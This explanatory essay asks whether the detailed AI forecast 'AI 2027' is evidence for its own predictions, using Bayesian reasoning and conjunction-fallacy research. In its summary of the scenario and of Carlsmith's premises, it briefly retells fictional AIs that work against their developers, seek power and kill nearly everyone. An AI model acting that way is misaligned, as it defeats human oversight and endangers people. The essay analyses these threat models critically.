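# Whether a detailed forecast of an AI future is evidence for it

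## What a detailed AI forecast is, and what counts as evidence for one

A scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of the future that its authors offer as a prediction. Forecasts about artificial intelligence are often single figures, such as the year in which machines will match people, but a scenario forecast describes what particular companies, governments and AI models do in particular months. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a much-discussed example, in which AI systems overtake people at every intellectual task by the end of 2027. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, said in a podcast interview (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that it had moved many readers in what he considered the right direction, towards the view that this could happen quickly.

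Suppose one such reader gives a 10% chance to the claim that AI systems will far surpass the best humans at every cognitive task by the end of 2030. After reading the document, she gives it 25%. She follows the field closely and already knew every test result and investment figure in the document. The parts that were new to her describe a fictional company and a theft that has not happened. What has she learned from reading it?

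### AI 2027 as a document

*AI 2027* appeared on 3 April 2025 with five listed authors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project to produce it, wrote it with Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander then rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

The story opens in mid-2025 with AI agents that can order a burrito but often bungle the job. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain. In the first half, which a user named Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain makes algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 than it would without AI assistants. In January 2027 a newer model, Agent-2, triples the pace, and in February Chinese spies steal it. AI systems then improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and within the year this loop leads to superintelligence. Researchers find signs that the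 AI is working against them, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with a bioweapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design, which works.

The authors wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis in assigned roles, and on comments from more than 100 readers. They wrote the race ending first. They added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises and, Lifland told AXRP, because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were.

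"Our goal is predictive accuracy," Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote. On the large questions (the timing, whether the AIs turn against people, and how far governments step in), they tried to write down what they thought most likely, but they had to fill in details that they thought individually unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AIs in the story acquire. They also did not pick the most likely event at every step, since that would make the future too uneventful. If a startling event has a 3% chance of happening in any month, the best guess for each month is that it does not happen, yet the chance that it happens at least once in two years is about 52%.

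Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extrapolated straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. They described their forecast after that as much less grounded, and thought the decisive stretch of 2027 could plausibly go about five times slower or faster than they had written.

The title of *AI 2027* caused confusion about how sure the team was of that year. On 22 November 2025 the team added a note saying that 2027 had been their modal (single most likely) year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. This was consistent with the launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, in which Alexander (2025) called it an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that it was faster than about four in five of the futures the team thought possible. Several newspapers nonetheless implied that the team had been sure of 2027, and the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our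 AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) replied that they never had been. So one has to pick a claim before asking whether anything supports *AI 2027*. One candidate is "superintelligence will arrive in December 2027", and a much safer one is "superintelligence may well arrive within a few years".

### Planning scenarios and bare estimates

Military planners also write detailed scenarios that may never happen. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes how planners choose them. They look for situations that are plausible, consequential and in need of preparation, without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds. A crisis over Taiwan deserves a plan even if most analysts think it unlikely. A planning scenario therefore comes without a probability, and having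 only a 5% chance of happening is not a flaw in it.

A bare probability estimate gives a number without describing how the outcome would come about. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median answer for when machines would outperform people at every task was 2047. Events can prove such an estimate right or wrong, but it is of limited use to anyone who has to act. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a decision-maker can learn little from a "20 percent chance" about whether a given course of action would change it.

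A scenario forecast is as detailed as a planning scenario, but like a bare estimate, it is meant to be believed. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they aim for predictive accuracy, and they defend the attempt by comparing it to the US military gaming out a war over Taiwan. That comparison is a decent reason to write a scenario but no reason to believe it, because the military would run the Taiwan exercise at almost any probability of war.

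### How an observation changes a probability

The usual standard for changing one's mind is Bayes' theorem, after the British cleric Thomas Bayes, whose essay on it came out posthumously in 1764. Its most convenient form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Write H for the claim, E for an observation, and P(H | E) for the probability of H given E. Then:

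P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side is the odds after the observation (the posterior), and the first bracket is the odds before it (the prior). The second bracket is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes this ratio as the degree to which a hypothesis "surpasses its negation as a predictor of the data".

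The reader in the example began at 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9. Suppose she then observes something that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Her odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%. Counting cases gives the same result. Imagine 100 situations like hers, with the claim true in 10 and false in 90. If the observation turns up in 60% of the true cases and 20% of the false ones, she would see it in 6 true cases and 18 false ones. The claim is true in 6 of those 24 cases, or 25%.

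Only the ratio of the two chances matters, so an observation with a 3% chance if the claim is true and a 1% chance if it is false would also have raised her probability to 25%. If the ratio is 1, her probability stays at 10%, however striking the observation was.

Evidence with a ratio of 3 for a claim about superintelligence would have to be information about the system, meaning an observation whose probability depends on the actual state of AI systems and their development. Examples include a measurement, a test result, or a company's internal record of how much of its research its own models carry out. Sarma and colleagues mention one from December 2025, when METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take people nearly five hours. That was above the trend of earlier models. Such a result is presumably more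 likely if AI is advancing fast enough to reach superintelligence by 2030 than if it is not, though how much more likely is open to dispute.

### Expecting to be convinced

A second rule follows from the first, and it bears directly on the reader who opens a famous scenario with a fair idea of what it will do to her. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, gave it that name; statisticians know it as the law of total expectation. Average the probabilities that you might end up with, weight each by your chance of ending up there, and the result must equal the probability that you hold now:

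P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not-E) × P(H | not-E)

Let E be a measurement above trend, with the same figures as before. She has a 24% chance of seeing E. In the other 76 of 100 cases, the measurement is at or below trend, and the claim is true in 4 of those 76.

| Result | Chance beforehand | Probability of the claim afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above trend | 24% | 25% | 6% |
| At or below trend | 76% | 5.3% | 4% |
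| Total | 100% | | 10% |

The possible rise of 15 points is balanced by a more likely fall of about 5. Yudkowsky concludes that one can look for evidence to test a theory but never to confirm it, because no honest search raises one's confidence on average.

The same rule applies when the reader takes in a scenario instead of a measurement. She breaks it if she expects, before reading, to finish at 25% whatever the scenario says. If she has grounds for 25% afterwards, she already had them before she started. For the reading to count as a test, she would have to name a version of the scenario that would have left her below 10%, perhaps one whose plot stopped making sense halfway or worked only with absurd luck.

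Under this rule, a text can still raise the probability that nearly all its readers assign to a forecast without misleading them. An accurate report of a surprising test result also moves nearly all its readers in the same direction, and it should. The rule limits what one person can expect before she knows the outcome, so it doesn't require people who learn the same outcome to split evenly between raising and lowering their probabilities.

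### Probability, support and persuasiveness

When the reader says that *AI 2027* "makes a strong case", she could mean that superintelligence by 2030 is now probable, that the document gives reason to think it more probable than before, or that the story gripped her. Each can be true without the others, and only the second is about the evidence the document provides.

In *Probability and Inductive Logic*, Eagle (2023) distinguishes overall support, a claim's probability given all the evidence, from incremental support, the increase in probability from a particular piece of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. An American picked at random at the start of 2000 had a 0.87% chance of dying that year. Learning that the person is 75 or older raises the odds of death about tenfold, which is strong incremental support, but the probability is still only 8.2%. A claim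 can also have a probability of 95% and gain no support from the latest argument for it.

The authors were open about caring whether the scenario was persuasive. Alexander hoped it would make a timeline of three to five years "feel plausible", or at least get people to argue over specifics, and Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Both remarks are about how readers respond to the scenario, not about a likelihood ratio.

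Experiments suggest that such feelings are only loosely tied to judgement. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports two in which people wrote stories about their own lives with the help of an AI system. In the first, with 1,007 participants, the stories were about a 14-month wait to see a specialist after cuts to medical training grants. In the second, with 894, they were about a cyberattack on satellites that disrupted daily life. Compared with people who read an expert's story on the same topic, the writers felt closer to the risk, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. Their views on policy moved by 0.16 and 0.54, so similar gains in closeness accompanied quite different changes in policy views. The results show that people can feel closer to a risk after helping to invent events that involve it. They cannot show whether this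 makes a forecast seem more probable, because the researchers did not measure how probable participants thought the events were.

People can also give too little weight to a forecast that may be evidence, such as an expert's predicted date. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes a March 2024 survey in which some respondents were told that experts expected job-threatening AI by 2026, and others that it would come in 2030 or 2060. Those who read the early date were not significantly more alarmed than those who read a distant one. Nobody in the survey read a full scenario, so it is only a guess that one would have alarmed them more.

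### The argument that a story is no evidence

With these pieces in place, the case against the reader's move from 10% to 25% is short.

1. An observation supports a claim only if it is likelier when the claim is true than when the claim is false.
2. A story that reports no observation of AI systems is equally available either way. Its authors could have written the same pages in a world that is heading for superintelligence by 2030 and in a world that is not.
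3. Reading the story therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and it gives the claim no support.

Yudkowsky's *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007) makes a related argument about films. He complained that people respond to any talk of advanced AI by citing *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*, as though they were records of real events. He also raised the natural reply that science fiction is someone's attempt to picture the future, so we might as well use the thinking its author has already done. That reply is stronger for *AI 2027*, which was meant to be accurate, than for a film made to sell tickets.

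The first premise is close to a definition, and it is hard to deny for observations. But people also change their minds without observing anything, when they work out what follows from their existing beliefs or come across a possibility they had never considered. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that describing the whole picture made them notice connections they had missed and realise that some possibilities were more or less likely than they had thought. The textbook form of Bayes' theorem describes someone who has already drawn every consequence and listed every possibility. The likelihood ratio of a text does not determine whether, or how much, someone who has not done this can be justified in changing their mind in these ways.

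The second premise makes two assumptions. One is that the story reports no observation. That is true for the reader in the example only because she already knew the facts it cites. Someone who first learns of a trend in test scores from a footnote to *AI 2027* has received information about the system, and may update on the trend as if she had found it in a table.

The other assumption, that the same pages could have been written as easily in either world, is more open to dispute. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. If people with his experience tend to write alarming scenarios when the situation is alarming and dull ones when it is not, then his writing this one is some evidence, much as a witness's statement is. Some stories are also harder to write than others. Lifland told AXRP that the team spent a while on a good ending in which humanity had more than two or three months to make its AI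 safe, but could not produce one that seemed realistic. That may reflect how the world is, or only the writers' assumptions.

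## How added detail changes the probability of a scenario

Most of what was new to readers of *AI 2027* was fictional detail. Detail makes a story easier to picture, but it also makes the story less likely to come true, and people are bad at noticing this.

### The conjunction rule

For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

since every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not the events have anything to do with each other. At best, a further detail leaves the probability where it was, and only if it was certain to come along with the rest.

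For a longer story, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps, each taken on the assumption that all the earlier steps have happened:

P(A1 and … and A8) = P(A1) × P(A2 | A1) × … × P(A8 | A1 and … and A7)

The "race" ending of *AI 2027* splits into eight steps fairly naturally:

1. AI assistants make algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026.
2. A newer model triples the pace in January 2027.
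3. Chinese spies steal that model in February.
4. AI systems take over most of the research.
5. Superintelligence arrives by the end of the year.
6. Researchers find signs that the AI is working against them.
7. The company carries on regardless.
8. The AIs kill nearly everyone in 2030.

The reader can think nearly every step likely and still have to conclude that the whole story is unlikely. Suppose she gives each of the eight steps an 80% chance, given the ones before it. (The figure is only for illustration, and it is high for a theft in a particular month.) The probability that every step so far has happened is about 51% after three steps, 33% after five and 17% after all eight. If she also includes the particular goals that the AIs acquire, to which Lifland gave perhaps 10% or 20%, the total drops to 2% or 3%.

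### The forecasters in Istanbul

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people readily break this rule. Their best-known example is Linda, who is 31, outspoken and very bright, and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

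The experiment closest to a scenario forecast took place in July 1982, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The others estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. Everyone answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean was 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times the 0.14% for the suspension alone.

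The effect was smaller in a similar experiment on 245 students in Canada. Those who read about a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people gave it a probability of 2.2%, while those who read about a California earthquake causing such a flood gave it 3.1%.

The earthquake and the invasion both supply a cause, which seems to be a large part of why they make the scenarios seem more probable. In another experiment, students ranked the possible findings of a police investigation into a convicted smuggler. Only 23% ranked his having killed an employee as more likely than his being a drug addict, but 50% did when the finding added that he killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect when it explains the act, is fairly likely in itself, and doesn't come to mind unprompted. The theft in *AI 2027*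 fits that description fairly well, because it gives the American side a reason to hurry, is the kind of thing spies do, and would not have occurred to many readers.

Expertise did little to prevent this error. When Tversky and Kahneman asked practising doctors to rank a patient's likely symptoms, an average of 91% ranked an unlikely symptom as less likely than a combination that included it. Training in statistics did help people who rated both statements about Linda side by side. Only 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got them wrong. The training made no difference when separate groups each saw only one of the statements. Someone reading a scenario forecast is usually in this second, harder position, because she isn't asked to compare the detailed scenario with the bare claim.

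### Charging for each detail

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Burdensome Details*, applies these results to futurists' predictions. He imagines a futurist describing humanity's descent into a nanotechnology war that begins when China refuses to abide by an arms-control agreement, and asks how the futurist knows it will be China. He advises readers to consider each detail separately, ask how anyone knows it, and lower the scenario's probability for each one.

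He measures the "absurdity" of a prediction in bits, on a logarithmic scale where each bit halves the probability. In his example, if President Reagan cutting support for local governments has an absurdity of 1 bit and his supporting unwed mothers has 4, then both together have 5, or a chance of 1 in 32. People tend to average the two instead, so that the plausible prediction makes up for the implausible one. On this scale, each of the 80% steps above adds about a third of a bit, which hardly seems to matter, but eight of them add 2.6 bits.

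Yudkowsky also warns against accepting a whole package of strange ideas because someone has argued well for one of them. The straight-line trends behind *AI 2027* are decent support for the parts of the story about computing power, but not for the theft of model weights or the oversight committee.

The Istanbul result doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong. In a comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Nick Tarleton points out that the forecasters who read about Poland may have learned of a likely route to a suspension that the others had overlooked, in which case the lower estimate was the wrong one. The reader who began at 10% has the same problem. Suppose she finishes *AI 2027* and gives the story itself a probability of 25%. By the conjunction rule, superintelligence by 2030 must be at least as probable as a story that contains it. She can restore consistency by lowering her estimate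 for the story or by raising her estimate for the bare claim to 25%, and the rule doesn't determine which. But if a well-chosen motive and a plausible theft had inflated her estimate for the story, raising her estimate for the claim to match would inflate that too.

### Did the participants misunderstand the question?

*The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) argues that many people in these experiments were sensibly answering a different question. In ordinary speech, "probable" can mean plausible or conceivable, and an experimenter who describes Linda at length seems to want people to use the description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, and 15 broke the rule. They then asked the students to explain "probability" to an imaginary participant who did not know the word. Only 7 of the 39 explanations had a mathematical meaning.

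In a second experiment, with 90 students in Salzburg, some participants first rated how well Linda matched their idea of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. This gave her description a purpose before they judged probabilities. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. In a third experiment, Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked 20 students how many of 200 women were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, and no student gave a higher number for feminist bank tellers.

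Wording accounts for a good share of the Linda result, but not all of it. Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated the objection and tested students with a bet that never mentioned probability. Students chose a sequence of colors and would win $25 if it came up in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green in front, which can't occur unless the shorter one does too. About two-thirds of the students chose the longer sequence, including 65% of those playing for real money. The review chapter *What Can the Conjunction Fallacy Tell Us About Human Reasoning?* covers later experiments in which people bet real money on future events. The mistake became less common, but most participants still made it.

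"And" is also ambiguous, as Gigerenzer, Hertwig and others have argued. An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are only one of the two. "Bank teller", printed next to "bank teller and active feminist", may also suggest a bank teller who is not a feminist. Researchers have tried stating that both events must happen for a bet to pay, adding "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option, and using diagrams afterwards to check how people had understood the sentence. The review chapter concludes that the original error rates were somewhat inflated, but that a suitable problem with careful wording can still produce the error in more than half of judgements.

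These objections apply less to the Istanbul forecasters than to the students given the Linda problem. No forecaster saw both statements, so they had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion", and they gave numerical estimates instead of a ranking. They might, however, have estimated how likely a suspension would be *if* Russia invaded. Tversky and Kahneman suspected a milder effect, in which this conditional probability acts as an anchor and pulls the estimate upwards. They tested this with a question about a health survey. People who made the conjunction error estimated, on average, that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. People asked what share of men over 55 had had a heart attack said 59%, so the first group had not simply answered that question instead.

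### Support mistaken for probability

Crupi, Fitelson and Tentori (2007), in *Probability, Confirmation, and the Conjunction Fallacy*, agree that the judgement is a mistake but think it stems from a sound one. On their account, people judge how strongly the evidence supports the added detail (incremental support) instead of how probable the whole description is (overall support). Linda's history strongly supports her being a feminist, so "feminist bank teller" feels like the better answer.

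The review chapter describes experiments in which Tentori and colleagues tested this by separating how strongly the evidence supports an added detail from how probable the detail is. One experiment concerned a person with a degree in violin performance. Participants chose the most probable of three statements: that this person is an expert mountaineer, is an expert mountaineer who gives music lessons, or is an expert mountaineer who owns an umbrella. Owning an umbrella is very probable because nearly everyone does, but the violin degree does not support it. Of the participants who mistakenly chose one of the two longer statements, 83% chose the one about music lessons.

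If this is right, it is a problem for scenario forecasts. A good scenario writer picks events that the earlier events support, and each turn in *AI 2027* follows sensibly from the last. A reader could correctly judge that a step fits what came before and still be wrong to treat that fit as a reason to think the whole story probable.

More recent results are less clear. In *An evaluation of the role of inductive confirmation* (2023), Fisk, Marshall and colleagues gave 80 people five such problems, including Linda and the violinist, and asked how strongly the evidence supported each detail. Stronger support was associated with higher estimates for the detail by itself, but not significantly with how often people made the mistake. *The conjunction fallacy* (2025) identifies a flaw in the violinist experiment, which is that music lessons are more relevant than umbrellas to a conversation about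 a violinist. Making a detail relevant was enough to raise the rate of error, even without making the detail more probable or better supported.

These papers disagree more about what causes the error than about whether it exists. In *The conjunction fallacy in perception*, Molnár, Fiser and Koblinger (2026) object that most of the research relies on short, ambiguous stories, and they designed visual tasks to avoid them. Their objection is fair if the aim is to understand the mind in general, but it matters less here because a scenario forecast is also a story.

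One easy way to reduce this error is to ask for counts instead of percentages. In the heart-attack survey, 65% of participants got the question wrong when Tversky and Kahneman asked for percentages. That share fell to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they also asked how many were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could similarly imagine 100 futures in which AI triples the pace of research in January 2027, and ask in how many of them spies have stolen the model by the end of February.

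### Multiplying too many steps

People can overapply the rule that added detail makes a scenario less likely. They can make almost any claim look improbable by splitting it into enough steps, giving each a modest probability, and multiplying these together. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. The error usually comes from ignoring how the steps depend on each other, or from ignoring other routes to the same outcome.

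When the steps in a scenario are linked, multiplying their individual probabilities can make the scenario look much less likely than it is. Suppose eight steps all depend on whether AI progress is fast, which has a 50% chance. Each step has a 90% chance if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow, so each is 50% likely overall. Multiplying those eight probabilities gives 0.4%. But if progress is fast, all eight steps happen 43% of the time, so the true probability is about 22%, more than 50 times higher. The formula at the start of this section avoids this error only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Such probabilities are hard to estimate, because by the sixth step the forecaster has to imagine a world in which five surprising things have already happened.

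The probability of an outcome includes every way it could happen, including those a scenario leaves out. The 17% above was for a story in which spies steal a particular model and a company ignores a particular warning. Superintelligence could arrive without either event. If there were five other ways for it to arrive, none overlapping and each with a 5% chance, the total probability would be 42%.

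Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written for the funder Open Philanthropy, is the standard example of an estimate built from steps. He divided the claim that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on those before it:

| Premise | Carlsmith's probability |
|---|---|
| Building AI systems that plan, act on their plans and understand their situation becomes feasible | 65% |
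| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Making them safe is much harder than making them unsafe but attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises by between 6 and 12 percentage points each is enough to double the product, and few people could say with confidence whether the third premise's probability should be 40% or 46%.

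Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's figure was much too low. In a 2022 essay, *AGI Ruin Scenarios Are Likely (and Disjunctive)*, he reversed the structure of Carlsmith's argument, saying that a good outcome requires several separate things to go right and that ruin follows if any of them fails. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if survival needs three things that are each 60% likely given the others, the chance of survival is about 22% and the chance of ruin is about 78%.

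Neither way of dividing the problem is wrong in itself. Carlsmith's premises are conditional and fairly broad, so he avoids the cruder versions of the fallacy. But a person who is reluctant to use probabilities near 0% or 100% will tend to give a low probability to whichever outcome they divide into steps. Calculating it both ways is a useful check, because the probabilities of catastrophe and no catastrophe must add up to 100%.

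### Why the most likely story runs fast

A scenario's dates will tend to be too early even if every step in it is the most likely one. Suppose a project has eight stages. Each has a 70% chance of going smoothly and taking three months, and otherwise takes a year. The most likely sequence is that all eight go smoothly and the project takes two years, but the chance of that is only 6%. At least one delay is almost certain, and the median time for the whole project is three and a half years.

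MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, which gives one researcher's own views, describes the scenario's method as imagining the most plausible next step each time. The reviewer compares the result to the planning fallacy, in which people underestimate how long a project will take because they picture it going to plan. The real world contains surprises such as tariffs on chips, terrorist attacks, wars and chief executives who turn out to be criminals. Some surprises would speed AI up, but a stage expected to take three months can be shortened by at most three months, while a war could delay it by years. Kokotajlo and colleagues had not always chosen the most likely event, but the reviewer still found the story "unrealistically smooth".

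Adding a shock doesn't solve the problem. Including an invasion of Taiwan, for example, would make a scenario more realistic because it would contain a shock, but specifying which one would make it less so. Tversky and Kahneman had noticed the same difficulty in scenarios generally. Scenarios favour the success of a plan, which happens through a series of likely steps, over its failure, which can happen in many unlikely ways.

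A team can publish a story that ends in 2027 and still expect things to take longer, because the most likely date can be earlier than the median. At the time of the MIRI review, forecasts on Metaculus and Manifold for the arrival of human-level AI peaked around the end of 2027 but had a median in 2031. MIRI's reviewer predicted that people would look back on *AI 2027* as too fast because some unlikely event it left out had happened. A reader who takes the story's final date as her own best estimate ignores such delays. She can correct for this by adding time, even if she doesn't know what will cause the delay.

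### What "roughly right" means

The natural defence of a scenario is that nobody meant it to come true in every detail. In another comment under Yudkowsky's essay, a reader argues that detailed stories of the future usually mean "something like this will happen", and that they include specifics because many people struggle with abstractions. The commenter adds that some readers will still mistake the fictional details for the claim.

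The probability that something like the story happens can be far higher than the probability of the exact story, because it is the sum of the probabilities of every future similar enough to count. *Burdensome details*, a short reference entry, explains that each detail in a claim needs its own evidence, but that one can sum over the details the claim leaves open. If it doesn't matter whether the thieves are Chinese or Russian, or whether there is any theft at all, the sum includes all those futures.

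Removing detail from a forecast also makes it less informative. Tversky and Kahneman compare a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% with one of between 3% and 12%. The wider range is more likely to be right, but the narrower one may well be more useful. If *AI 2027* were reduced to the claim that "AI will matter a great deal this century", it would be roughly right in nearly any future that worries anybody, but it wouldn't help someone decide what to do in 2026.

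People who admire the scenario disagree about what would count as it coming true. MIRI's reviewer expects humanity to lose control in 2028 instead of late 2027, and considers the difference hardly worth mentioning. But the reviewer thinks the scenario is very wrong to show one company months ahead of its rivals, and doubts that China will have stolen the model by February 2027. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'*, a critique by another sympathetic reader, calls most of the scenes sober extrapolations. It also calls it fairly plausible that most of the company's staff will reach a point where they can no longer contribute, but says this will probably happen decades later. If superintelligence arrives in 2028 from a tight race between several companies, the scenario will have been nearly right about the dates and wrong about part of the plot, whereas if one dominant company gets there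 in 2055, it will have been right about that part of the plot and wrong about the dates.

Unless people decide beforehand what counts as "roughly right", they can choose a standard that suits the result. Suppose there are three reasonable standards, one about dates, one about plot and one about how dangerous the AI turns out to be, and each has an independent 20% chance of being met. A supporter who will settle for any of them has a 49% chance of being able to call the scenario roughly right, while a critic who needs only one failure has a 99% chance of being able to call it wrong. If they agree on one standard in advance, those chances fall to 20% and 80%.

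## Experiments on imagining and explaining an outcome

After reading *AI 2027*, a careful reader can find superintelligence by 2030 more likely than she did before, even if she allows for the extra detail and decides in advance what would count as the forecast coming true. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this experience since the 1970s. They ask people to imagine or explain an event that has not happened, without giving them any new information about it, and then ask how likely it is. People usually rate the event as more likely than they otherwise would.

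### Carter, Ford and a football team

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) studied 97 undergraduates before the 1976 American presidential election, asking some to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Kitzmann and Mistele point out in *The Availability Heuristic* that the students knew the scene was hypothetical. Carroll compared the two groups with each other, so the difference doesn't show how much either group's estimate changed.

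In his second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season "bowl" game. But the two groups did not differ in the season record they predicted.

This is odd, because a team generally earns its invitation by winning games. The students seem to have changed their minds about the invitation, which was the memorable ending, but not about the wins that would lead to it. A reader of *AI 2027* can check whether she has done the same. If she now thinks superintelligence by 2030 is more likely, but expects the same test scores and spending on computing power next year as she did before, her new estimate probably doesn't come from a changed view of how fast AI is advancing.

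### Explaining why it would happen

In 1977, Ross, Lepper and colleagues ran the first experiment that asked people to explain an event, according to Hirt and Markman's *Multiple Explanation* (1995). Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients and explained in writing something a patient might have done later in life, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps. They knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it still thought the patient more likely to do it.

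Researchers have since found the same effect with elections, sporting events, theories about society and people's predictions about themselves. In one experiment, people who explained why they might do well on an upcoming anagram test then thought they were more likely to succeed. Anderson found in 1983 that people were still more confident in a theory a week after an experimenter had led them to explain it, so putting *AI 2027* aside for a few days may not be enough to remove the effect.

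It is less clear what explaining adds to imagining. In both of Carroll's experiments, students who explained the imagined event gave much the same predictions as students who only imagined it. *Use of the availability heuristic in probability estimates of future events* (Levi and Pryor, 1987) distinguishes imagining an outcome from imagining reasons for it. A scenario forecast supplies both an outcome and reasons. The difference matters to a reader deciding whether to trust her reaction, because she can judge whether a reason is good but can't do the same with a mental picture of a data centre full of AI researchers.

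### Outcomes that are hard to imagine

Carroll attributed his results to the availability heuristic, Tversky and Kahneman's term for judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This is a reasonable rule of thumb because common things are usually easier to remember, but it fails when something other than frequency makes an example easy to think of.

Kitzmann and Mistele describe one such failure. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many committees of two they could form from a group of ten, and how many committees of eight. People gave higher numbers for the committees of two, which are easier to picture. The answer is 45 in both cases, because each choice of two people leaves a different group of eight.

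If people judge an outcome's likelihood by how easily they can imagine it, trying to imagine one that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman and colleagues (1985) tested this with a disease. Some participants read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, while others read about obscure ones, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading the description, imagining the easy symptoms made people think they were more likely to catch the disease, and trying to imagine the difficult ones made them think it less likely.

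Asking someone to picture an AI takeover won't necessarily make her more worried about it. If she can picture it only vaguely, she may conclude that it is far-fetched. *AI 2027* makes a takeover much easier to picture by describing the company, the spies and the committee meeting. This may correct for a failure of imagination, or it may make an unlikely event seem more likely than it is. The disease experiment can't distinguish between these, because how easily a person can picture a symptom is little evidence of her chance of falling ill.

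How easily people recall examples can also matter more than how many they recall. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) asked people to recall either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve had more evidence that they were assertive, but they rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because they had struggled to fill the list. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave people another explanation for how easy or hard the task felt. This is encouraging for readers of *AI 2027*, because those who remember that Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them engaging have another explanation for why the story is so easy to take in.

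The same thing can happen when people weigh strong evidence against an unlikely excuse. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments in which mock jurors read about a murder. The defendant's DNA matched a sample from the crime, and he claimed the match was a coincidence. Jurors gave his claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

Historical examples are harder to interpret. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a guide for intelligence analysts, says that when American policymakers made their early decisions on Vietnam, two scenarios that came easily to mind strongly influenced what they expected to happen. These were the failure of appeasement before the Second World War and the successful intervention in Korea. There was no comparison group of policymakers unaware of these precedents, so it is hard to know what they would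 have decided without them.

### Treating a hypothesis as true

Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), a review of these experiments, proposes a different mechanism. To imagine or explain something, people have to assume for a moment that it is true. They then ask how well it accounts for what they know. On this view, any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true raises their confidence in it, whether or not they picture it vividly.

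Koehler argues that this temporary assumption changes how people frame the problem, weigh evidence and search for more information, all at the expense of other possibilities. A reader following OpenBrain through 2026 might ask how the company will get to superintelligence instead of what AI will be like in 2030. She might take an impressive test result as a sign that the story is coming true, although the result would also fit a slower future. She is also more likely to look up the next model's release date than how long it takes to connect a data centre to the grid.

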